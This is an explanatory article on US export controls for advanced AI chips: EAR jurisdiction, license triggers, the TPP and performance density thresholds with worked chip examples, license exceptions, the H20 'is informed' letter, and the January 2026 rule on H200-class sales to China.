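# US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking inputs: rules that apply without a named buyer, and what sellers must check

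## How a US export control comes to apply to a sale

Export controls require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country or change hands abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most US controls on commercial technology. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to limit China's access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, and to related servers, memory and factory tools. The latest large revision of the EAR took effect on November 19, 2026.

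A sale of AI chips can need a US export license even if no agency has ever heard of the buyer. BIS keeps a list of named companies, the Entity List, but much of the law on AI chips also applies to buyers who aren't on it. A sale can need a license because of what the item is and where it is going, or because of what the buyer means to do with it. A seller can screen a name against a list in seconds, but finding out who owns a customer, or whose software will run on its servers, can take weeks.

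The EAR treat jurisdiction and license requirements separately. A sale needs a license if BIS has jurisdiction over the item and a provision requires a license for that particular transaction.

### Items "subject to the EAR"

An item within BIS's jurisdiction is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, covers everything physically in the United States, including goods passing through between two foreign countries. It also covers everything of US origin, wherever it is now, so a US-made server that has spent three years in Dubai is still subject to the EAR. Published information is excluded, as are the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

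Foreign-made goods can be subject to the EAR because of the US parts inside them. Under the de minimis rule, the seller divides the value of the controlled US content by the value of the whole item. The item stays outside the EAR if that share is no more than 25 percent for most destinations, or 10 percent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. For example, a foreign-made machine worth $1,000,000 that contains $200,000 of controlled US parts has a share of 20 percent, so it is subject to the EAR if shipped to Iran but not if shipped to Vietnam.

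According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, US parts generally count as "controlled" in that sum only if they would themselves need a license or a license exception to reach the final destination, so the controlled content of the same product can vary by destination. Some items have no de minimis level. Certain chipmaking machines fall under the EAR if they contain a single US-origin chip of a specified kind and are going to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the data center control of November 2026 has no de minimis level either.

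The other way foreign-made goods can become subject to the EAR is through the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how an item was made, regardless of what it contains. The rule can cover an item that is the direct product of specified technology or software subject to the EAR, such as a chip that engineers laid out with US design software. It can also cover an item made in a plant if the plant, or a major component of it, is itself a direct product of specified US technology or software. BIS defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory has tools that derive from US technology, so this second test covers many items.

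There are several foreign direct product rules, and each combines a product test with a test of where the product is going or who is involved. Some apply only when a company with a particular footnote on the Entity List is a party to the deal or will use the item. Others depend on the destination, such as Russia or Iran. The advanced computing rule covers AI chips and the computers that contain them, and any location in the world meets its destination test. An AI chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with US-derived tools is therefore subject to the EAR when it is shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, even though it never enters the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide reach. The same rule removed a separate foreign direct product rule for AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls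 In The Cloud* (2026).

### Four triggers

Selling an item that is subject to the EAR requires a license only if one of four triggers applies. A US-made office chair, for example, is subject to the EAR, but its maker can ship it to most of the world without a license.

| Trigger | A sale that needs a license | Must the buyer be on a list? |
|---|---|---|
| Item and destination | A server full of advanced AI chips goes to a private company in Shanghai | No |
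| Named party | An ordinary US-made printer goes to a company whose Entity List entry covers all items subject to the EAR | Yes |
| End use | Chip-design software goes to a firm that will use it to design a leading-edge chip for production in China | No |
| "Is informed" letter | A chipmaker ships a model to China after a BIS letter has told it that the model needs a license | No |

To determine whether sending an item to a particular country requires a license, a seller first classifies the item. Each entry on the Commerce Control List, which BIS publishes, has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips, based on measures of computing performance, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Each entry lists the reasons for control, and other parts of the EAR specify which countries each reason applies to. If a reason listed for the item applies to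 the destination, the seller needs a license, regardless of who the buyer is or how it plans to use the item.

Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List are classified as EAR99. According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's export guidance for its researchers, these items are exempt from the list-based controls but can still need a license because of the recipient or the end use. A printer, for example, can need a license for either reason.

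End-use controls depend on how the buyer will use the item. ESD Alliance (2026), a trade group for makers of chip-design software, published slides by lawyers from the firm Covington that describe several of these controls. One requires a license for design software when the seller knows that someone will use it to design an advanced chip for production in China. The requirement applies even if the software is going to a respectable engineering firm in a friendly country.

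BIS can impose a requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first rewriting the regulations. In August 2022, it used this power to require Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, to get a license before sending its A100 and H100 chips to China. For foreign-made items, BIS may give this notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. A company that receives no letter is still responsible for working out its own obligations.

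### Country Group D:5, Hong Kong and Macau

The phrase "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5" recurs throughout the chip rules. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo. As of the November 2026 rule, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua and North Korea among the members. Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe are also long-standing members. Membership changes with US embargo policy.

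BIS applies the same license requirements to Hong Kong as to the rest of China, according to its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that this is still the case. BIS treats Macau as a separate destination from China. The 2022 FAQs said the new China requirements did not cover Macau, but warned exporters to watch for red flags in shipments there. By October 2023, the chip rules expressly named Macau.

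The country-based rules apply to companies as well as to shipments. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that before the November 2026 rule, exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to supply them anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Such a company can be called a "restricted-country firm" for short, whether or not it appears on any list.

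### Why sellers and data centers outside the United States must comply

If a distributor in California ships a server to a reseller in Singapore, that is an export. If the reseller sends the server on to Jakarta, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the reseller instead sells it to another firm in Singapore, that is a transfer (in-country), which BIS defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. If the goods pass through a third port on the way, BIS still treats the shipment as going to its final destination.

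The license requirements apply to all three kinds of movement. They bind the reseller even if it has no American office, staff or bank account, because the server is subject to the EAR and the reseller is moving it. Complying with Singapore's export law does not satisfy the US requirements. General Prohibition 10 also forbids both US and non-US persons from dealing in an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) explains. A later buyer can therefore be liable for knowingly dealing in a server that someone else exported illegally.

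Export controls can apply to a data center operator even if its servers never leave the building, because a transfer includes a change of end use. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule of November 19, applies that idea to computing power by requiring a license from an operator that starts to supply large amounts of it to restricted-country firms, even if the original sale was lawful. Whether Congress has given BIS the power to do all of this is in dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the EAR.

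### Requirement, exception and review policy

A license requirement means the seller must apply for a license. A license exception in the EAR lets a sale go ahead without one if it meets set conditions. A license review policy determines whether BIS decides applications case by case or starts from a presumption of approval or denial, which an applicant or the agency can in principle overcome. News reports often say that Washington has "banned" or "allowed" a chip when the rule did neither.

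One rule can change the license requirement, the exceptions and the review policy at once. In October 2023, BIS (2023) extended the license requirement for advanced chips to more countries and created the Notified Advanced Computing exception. It also set a presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, and a presumption of approval for other destinations unless the item was for a restricted-country firm. By contrast, the January 15 rule on certain chips for China (Federal Register, 2026) changed the review policy. Sellers of those chips still need a license, but their chances of getting one are different.

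### Knowledge and strict liability

Several of these provisions apply only if the seller has "knowledge", which the EAR define more broadly than the ordinary meaning. It covers actual knowledge that something is so or is substantially certain to happen, and also awareness that it is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. If a two-person trading company with no data center orders 400 AI servers, for example, the order is a red flag, a sign that the destination, user or use may be forbidden. The seller must resolve the red flag before going ahead. If it ships without asking, it cannot later use as a defense that nobody told it where the servers were going.

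Most civil violations carry strict liability, meaning BIS does not have to prove that the seller knew it was breaking a rule or meant to. If a company ships a 4A090 server to Shanghai without a license because an engineer misread the specification sheet in good faith, it has still committed a violation, though the good faith may reduce the penalty.

Knowledge and strict liability apply at different stages. Where a provision mentions knowledge, it is part of the test for whether a license is required. A software company that does not know its product will help to design a chip for production in China needs no license under that end-use control, so it does not violate the control by selling without one. Strict liability applies when a license requirement exists and the company has failed to meet it. The item-and-destination trigger generally has no knowledge test, which makes classification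 mistakes dangerous.

A requirement can arise because a seller lacks some information about how its product will be used. The Covington slides for ESD Alliance describe one that applies when a seller knows that listed semiconductor software will be used in chip production at a factory in China but does not know whether the factory makes advanced chips. The November 2026 rule puts similar pressure on companies that sell to data centers. If a data center will not provide information about its customers, Katten reads the rule to mean that the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the refusal more mildly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

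### From named firms to a whole country: October 7, 2022

For some years before 2022, the best-known US measures against Chinese technology companies targeted specific companies by name. BIS put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and in 2020 it wrote a foreign direct product rule specifically for the listed Huawei companies. A Chinese firm not on the list could usually still buy the most advanced processors on the market.

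On October 7, 2022, BIS released a rule whose main controls no longer depended on naming the buyer. It created ECCNs for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and required a license to send either to anyone in China. It also added end-use controls on supercomputers and on the production of advanced chips, and a new ECCN for certain chipmaking equipment. Part of the rule still dealt with particular companies on the Entity List.

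BIS gave military reasons for the rule. Restating them a year later, it said it aimed to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. It argued that advanced chips and supercomputers help in developing weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, and that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of those weapons. BIS added that China sought this computing power to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. If that argument is right, the breadth of the rule follows fairly naturally, because a weapons laboratory can later use a model trained in a commercial data center, so a buyer's clean record offers limited reassurance.

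Companies filed objections that raised many of the issues disputed later. One commenter said that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful trade out of caution. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American products. Others complained that BIS had not consulted enough before acting. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could follow the rule, but simplified parts of it. It defended acting quickly, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and acquire key chipmaking tools.

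Lawyers at Morrison Foerster now describe a broader aim for the rules than BIS did in 2022. They see a long effort to keep companies headquartered in China from obtaining the computing power to develop and deploy frontier AI models, for civilian as well as military purposes.

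## The performance thresholds for AI chips

To find out whether a chip needs a license for China, a seller must calculate its performance using BIS's measures. ECCN 3A090 uses two, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and also takes into account the market the chip's maker intended it for. The type of chip matters much less, because the entry covers graphics processors, tensor processors, vision processors, programmable logic and custom-built chips if their performance figures are high enough.

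BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a short February rule that corrected a mistake in the entry's license table, contains the entry's full text. BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule lists changes for countries, data centers and foundries, but none to the performance limits.

### Total processing performance

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. TPP measures how many of these a chip can do, weighted by the length of the numbers:

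TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The 2 in the formula reflects the industry convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Data sheets usually give the doubled figure already, as TOPS for whole numbers or teraflops for floating-point numbers, so a seller can multiply that figure by the bit length without doubling it again. If the two numbers the chip multiplies have different bit lengths, the longer one applies.

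Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and halving the length often doubles the rate. Weighting by bit length stops a maker from raising or lowering its score just by quoting a different format. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers and 300 teraflops on 16-bit numbers both come to 4,800 TPP. If the formats give different scores, the highest score counts. If a chip has several processing units, the seller adds up their scores.

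The peak rate is the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in its own literature for "dense" matrices. Many AI chips can skip some of the zeros in a suitably arranged matrix, a feature called sparsity, and advertisements often quote the doubled rate that results. For example, Nvidia gives its GeForce RTX 4080 gaming card an 8-bit rate of about 780 teraflops with sparsity, which would be a TPP of about 6,240. The dense rate is half as high, so the correct TPP is about 3,120. The limit for gaming cards is 4,800, so a seller who used the rate with sparsity would wrongly conclude that the card was controlled.

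### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and one chip package can hold several. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors. These transistors have a raised or otherwise three-dimensional structure, and manufacturers have generally used them since the 16- and 14-nanometer generations.

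The figure on a specification sheet may therefore be the wrong one. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) explains how to measure the area:

- The whole of a logic die counts, including any memory cells built into it.
- In a package of small dies, or chiplets, the seller leaves out those with planar transistors.
- If a maker stacks logic dies on top of one another, the area of every level counts.
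- Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor do not count, because they are memory and not logic.

The whole die counts toward the area, so a maker that switches off part of a finished processor lowers both its TPP and its performance density. Nvidia relied on this for the H20, discussed below.

### The four branches, and chips for data centers

In this entry, 3A090.a covers the more powerful processors and 3A090.b the less powerful ones, and each paragraph has two branches. 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory. The table shows the processor limits and their effect on a sale to China. "NAC" is License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, which may let an exporter ship without a license if it notifies BIS first.

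| Branch | TPP | Performance density | Chip for data centers | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | License | License or NAC |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License | Outside 3A090 if TPP is below 4,800 |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 | License or NAC | Outside 3A090 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 | License or NAC | Outside 3A090 if TPP is below 4,800 |

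Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in 3A090.a.1, whatever its density. A data center chip is outside the entry if its TPP is below 1,600, if its TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400 and its density is below 3.2, or if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is below 1.6. The last combination is hard to achieve because a chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimeters of logic, far more than manufacturers can normally print as a single die.

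The last two columns differ because a note to the entry exempts a chip from 3A090.a and 3A090.b if it has a TPP below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A chip that began as a gaming product therefore counts as a data center chip if its maker also markets it for data centers. A customer who puts gaming cards in a server rack does not change their classification, because the note refers to the product's design and marketing, but an end-use control may still apply to the sale. For certain advanced chips, foundries and chip-packaging companies must presume that the product is in 3A090.a and for data centers unless they can show otherwise.

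The note exempts most gaming and workstation products from licensing, which leaves a gap because buyers can use ordinary graphics cards for AI work. The 4,800 ceiling narrows this gap by keeping the fastest cards covered by the entry.

### Three chips worked through

Many AI companies used Nvidia's H100 chip to train their models from 2023. For the version that goes into large servers, Nvidia gives a 16-bit rate of 1,979 teraflops with sparsity, or 989.5 without. The TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The 8-bit TPP is the same, because the rate without sparsity doubles to 1,979 teraflops while the bit length halves. The 64-bit rate is 67 teraflops, which gives a TPP of 4,288, but the seller ignores this figure because it is lower. The die measures 814 square millimeters, so the performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The H100 has more than three times the TPP needed for 3A090.a.1, and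 as a data center chip it is not eligible for NAC.

Nvidia designed the H20, a cut-down version of the H100, for China after BIS revised the limits in October 2023. It has the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H100 and a dense 16-bit rate of 148 teraflops, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. To fall under 3A090.b.1, it would need a TPP of 2,400, or 1.4 percent more. To fall under 3A090.b.2, it would need a density of 3.2. The H20 is therefore outside the entry, by a margin too small to be an accident. Nvidia prepared two less powerful data center chips at the same time, with similar margins. The L20 has a density of about 3.14, and the L2 has a TPP of about 1,544.

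The GeForce RTX 4090 is a gaming card from 2022. Its dense 8-bit rate is 660.6 teraflops, so its TPP is 660.6 × 8, or about 5,285. Dividing by a die area of 608.5 square millimeters gives a density of about 8.7. Because its TPP is above 4,800, the card is in 3A090.a.1 even though it is sold to gamers, but an exporter can try to use NAC. Nvidia instead released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The RTX 4090 D is outside 3A090, despite a density well above 5.92. Nvidia also sells the L40S, which is based on the same die design as the RTX 4090. Its TPP is only slightly higher than the RTX 4090's, at about 5,860, but NAC is not available for it because it is a data center product.

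### Boards, servers and ".z" items

Most buyers purchase chips already mounted on boards or inside servers. ECCN 4A090 covers boards and other components as well as whole computers. A single chip that meets the 3A090 limits is enough to bring the equipment under 4A090, so a server with one H100 has the same classification as a server with eight. Paragraph 4A090.b, meant for equipment with the less powerful 3A090.b chips, was for a time an empty placeholder, but BIS told exporters to still check such equipment against the conditions of NAC. BIS (2026) listed both 4A090.a and 4A090.b among the controlled items in its May 2026 guidance.

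Equipment is not controlled merely because it contains a chip that the data center note excludes from 3A090. A workstation with four RTX 4080 cards, for example, is outside 4A090. The cards' combined TPP is well above 4,800, but the limits in 3A090 apply to each chip separately.

Some equipment is already classified for another reason. A server with strong built-in encryption, for instance, may fall under one of the encryption entries in Category 5 of the Commerce Control List. In 2022 BIS addressed this overlap by extending the controls to any other item on the list that met or exceeded the 3A090 or 4A090 limits, so exporters had to search the whole list. In October 2023 BIS replaced that wording with a paragraph ending in ".z" in each of nine entries: 3A001, 4A003, 4A004, 4A005, 5A002, 5A004, 5A992, 5D002 and 5D992. A server classified as 5A002.z is subject to both the encryption controls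 and the AI chip controls.

When BIS first moved equipment into the ".z" paragraphs, it mistakenly removed several of the older reasons for control. A high-performance computer under 4A003 needed a license for every country except Canada under the national security controls, but one containing a 3A090 chip needed a license only for the shorter list of countries in the new chip rules. Adding an advanced AI chip therefore made a computer easier to export to many destinations. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) restored the older controls that April, so a seller now has to meet both sets.

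For a ".z" item, the exporter enters the ordinary classification, such as 5A002, in the government's electronic export system and writes ".z" at the start of the product description. BIS requires this filing for every destination country, even when the shipment is worth less than the usual $2,500 threshold.

### The license exceptions for lesser chips

In April 2024 BIS split NAC in two. NAC now covers exports and reexports to Macau and the D:5 countries, and to restricted-country firms anywhere. Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) covers shipments to and transfers within the other countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, the groups BIS uses for national security and missile technology concerns. It also covers transfers within Macau and the D:5 countries. Only NAC requires advance notice to BIS.

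BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* allows both exceptions for items in 3A090, 4A090 and the ".z" paragraphs, except those that meet the 3A090.a limits and are for data centers. In practice, the eligible chips are data center chips in 3A090.b and chips not for data centers with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

Suppose an exporter wants to send 200 RTX 4090 cards to an animation studio in Shanghai. It needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS through the agency's online system. The notification gives the model, TPP, performance density, quantity, value, parties and expected use. The exporter attaches a data sheet or other evidence of how the maker designs and markets the card. If it doesn't know the performance density, it can authorize BIS to ask the manufacturer. BIS allows only one end user per notification and does not allow a distributor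 to be a party, so a dealer cannot use the process for cards it doesn't yet have a customer for.

BIS then has 25 calendar days, during which it may tell the exporter that a license is necessary. Otherwise, on day 25, its tracking system shows either a confirmation number, which the exporter enters in the export filing, or a notice that NAC is not available. The 25-day count pauses during a lapse in the agency's funding from Congress, a disaster, or a long computer failure. One notification can cover several shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to the stated quantity and value.

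BIS looks at the buyer, the use and the quantity as well as the specifications, and can require a license application if it has national security concerns. Because eligibility depends on more than the specifications, BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips, and one exporter's confirmation doesn't cover another exporter selling the same card. The exceptions are also unavailable for most buyers and uses that need a license under the end-use and named-party rules, and for embargoed or sanctioned destinations such as Russia and Iran.

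An exporter that has to apply for a license is more likely to get one for these products than for an H100. In April 2024 BIS added a case-by-case review policy for them to its end-use controls because it considered them less sensitive and did not think they warranted a presumption of denial.

The February 2025 text of 3A090 also lists some exceptions that no longer exist. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule removed two of them, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance. Morrison Foerster reports that it kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing. NAC and ACA are older than the AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule rescinded.

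### From interconnect speed to performance density

The October 2022 version of 3A090 measured processing power in much the same way, but it covered a chip only if the chip scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip until that year, met both conditions because it scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

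The second condition had a technical rationale. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links between them are slow, the chips sit idle. A limit on interconnect speed could therefore hinder large-scale training while leaving chips available for smaller jobs.

Nvidia responded by selling chips with slower interconnects and the same processing power. The A800, an A100 with its interconnect speed reduced to 400 gigabytes per second, was on sale in China within weeks of the rule. The H800 was an H100 with its interconnect speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, and it had the same peak rate on the 8-bit and 16-bit numbers typical of AI work. Both chips complied with the published rule because BIS had restricted only chips that met both of two conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only interconnect speed,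 which was easier to give up than processing power.

In October 2023, BIS removed the interconnect condition and made the 4,800 limit sufficient by itself. This brought the A800 and H800 under control regardless of their interconnects. BIS also added a performance density threshold to stop buyers from combining many smaller data center chips to match the restricted ones. It simplified the calculations after working extensively with its industry advisory committees on the limits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) connects the change to BIS's aim of closing loopholes and notes the new duty to notify BIS about some chips just below the main limit.

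The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the requirement for its most powerful data center chips applied immediately. The H800s already in China remained useful. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, which performed close to the best American models of the time. Its engineers wrote software that let the chips compute while data was still moving between them. This is fairly strong evidence that BIS was right to stop using interconnect speed as a deciding test, at least where the developer has good engineers.

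Density limits have their own drawback, because they treat an efficient small chip more severely than an inefficient large one. Nvidia's L4, a low-power card for video and light AI work, has about one-eighth of the H100's TPP. But its die is only about 294 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 6.6 and puts it in 3A090.a.2 with the H100.

### The H20 letter

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a product to get around a limit and it still allowed AI work in China, she would control it the next day. The H20 nevertheless went on sale in 2024, and the government did not restrict it for more than a year.

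On April 9, 2025, the government informed Nvidia that it needed a license to send the H20 to China and the other D:5 countries, or to restricted-country firms. A few days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, neither of which is in the TPP formula. AMD, a rival chip designer, disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308.

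Nvidia first estimated that the letter would cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. The company later recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter and said it had been unable to ship a further $2.5 billion of H20 orders. A seller who checked the H20 against 3A090 that month would still have found that it exceeded none of the limits, because BIS had used its power to notify a single company instead of changing the published entry.

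The policy changed again in the summer of 2025, when the government became willing to grant licenses for the H20, though it kept the license requirement in force. In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licenses would be granted, and in August the government granted them for some Chinese customers' orders. President Trump said that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. At the end of August Nvidia said that it had not yet shipped any H20s under those licenses and that no regulation set out the 15 percent arrangement. Chinese regulators had meanwhile questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

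The episode makes designing to a published limit less valuable for chip designers. A chip takes years and large sums to develop, and a letter can end its sales in a day. BIS would reply that a fixed limit encourages companies to design just below it, as Nvidia had done twice, and that it needs a way to act faster than it can rewrite a rule. Both points seem right, but the H20 case suggests that the letter corrected an omission in the formula that BIS could have seen from the chip's specifications in 2023.

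### What TPP leaves out

The thresholds omitted memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its memory. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but it can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100.

The speed at which a chip reads its memory matters most when a language model is writing an answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token, or small piece of text. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, occupies 70 gigabytes. Reading it once takes at least 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 20.9 on an H100. For a single user, the H20 can therefore produce at most about 57 tokens per second and the H100 about 48, so the H20 is nearly a fifth faster despite having far less processing power.

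The advantage disappears when many people use the model at once. The chip can read the weights once for every user's next token, but it has to do the arithmetic for each user separately. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, or roughly 0.47 milliseconds at the H20's peak 8-bit rate. With about 44 simultaneous users, the H20 takes as long to do the arithmetic as the H100 takes to read the weights. With more users, the H100 is faster. These figures assume theoretical peak speeds and leave out the time needed to read each conversation's stored context, so long conversations favor the H20 more than this calculation suggests.

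Training depends much more on arithmetic than generating text does, because it processes large batches of text together. The same is true of reading a user's prompt before answering. For such work, the H100's peak rate is 6.7 times the H20's. TPP is therefore a reasonable measure of a chip's value for training but a poor measure of its value for generating text. This weakness has become more important since 2022, as developers have come to rely on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

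BIS has responded in several places without changing the TPP formula. Paragraph 3A090.c restricts high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It does not cover the memory inside an H20, because BIS excludes memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. The April 2025 letter used memory bandwidth directly. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on certain chips for China, also set a bandwidth limit, alongside a TPP threshold of 21,000.

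The November 2026 rule on data centers went back to measuring only processing power, with a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The two chips count equally because they have the same TPP, although the H200 can read its memory about 43 percent faster.

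## The January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved customers in China buy Nvidia's H200, a chip with nearly seven times the processing power of the H20. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial. BIS put the decision into effect with a final rule on January 15, 2026.

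Sellers still need a license. If an application meets the rule's conditions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the other reviewing agencies now decide it case by case, and they can still refuse. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial.

### Which chips and routes qualify

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). DRAM is a processor's working memory, and the bandwidth figure covers both memory in the same package and separate memory chips. The table compares four chips with these limits, using the makers' published rates. The last column shows whether each chip falls within the range of the import duty described below.

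| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review? | Within the duty's range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | No | No |

The H100 qualifies if the H200 does, because it has the same TPP and slower memory. Some summaries of the rule wrongly put it above the limits. The MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP limit, which suggests that BIS set the limits to fit the two chips it names as examples. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits.

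Only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau get case-by-case review. If Nvidia applied to ship an H200 directly from Taiwan, where the chips are made, to Shenzhen, the application would face a presumption of denial. The same presumption would apply to reexporting an H200 from Singapore to China, or to sending one from California to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia. The rule did not ease review for the other D:5 countries.

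### What an applicant must certify

An applicant must certify that it meets a list of conditions, or commit to submitting the certification before it exports anything. Otherwise, BIS applies the presumption of denial.

BIS's summary of the rule limits the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. The regulatory text has no such cutoff. It requires the applicant to report how many units it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, the chip's main specifications, and an explanation of any changes to them since launch. A chip first sold in 2027 would be ineligible according to the summary, but not clearly ineligible under the text.

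The US shipment figure also determines how many chips can go to China. The preamble caps shipments to China and Macau at 50 percent of shipments to US customers for use in the United States. The regulatory text measures this cap in aggregate TPP and counts US shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to US customers by that date, their aggregate TPP would be about 15.8 billion, and the cap would be about 7.9 billion, or 500,000 H200s. Counting chips and counting TPP give the same result for a single model, but the results could differ if BIS counted several models together, which the wording does not clearly exclude.

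The cap would let China receive up to a third of the combined US and Chinese total. An older chip has a larger allowance because all its past US sales count, but a chip made only for China, as Nvidia's H20 was, would have an allowance of zero.

Other conditions protect supply to American customers. The applicant must certify that its exports will not delay US customers' orders for any of its advanced chips that will be used in the United States. It must also certify that the China orders will not divert factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips for US users. The second certification is hard to verify. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the H200, uses closely related processes for the H200 and Blackwell chips, and divides its capacity among many customers. Nvidia knows its own orders, but it can't easily know what TSMC would otherwise have made for another company.

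An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export, though it may test a sample it selects from each batch. It checks that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must not be controlled by a restricted-country firm, and must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and the laboratory's clients then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. The BIS press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the testing as a check on performance and security, but the rule lists only performance measures.

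The applicant must also confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List or subject to certain US sanctions, and these barred parties may not use the chips remotely. The applicant must obtain a description of how the buyer screens its own customers, and must describe the physical security at the buyer's site. The preamble calls for "rigorous" screening, but the rule sets no minimum standard for screening or physical security, so the effect of these requirements depends largely on how critically BIS reads the descriptions.

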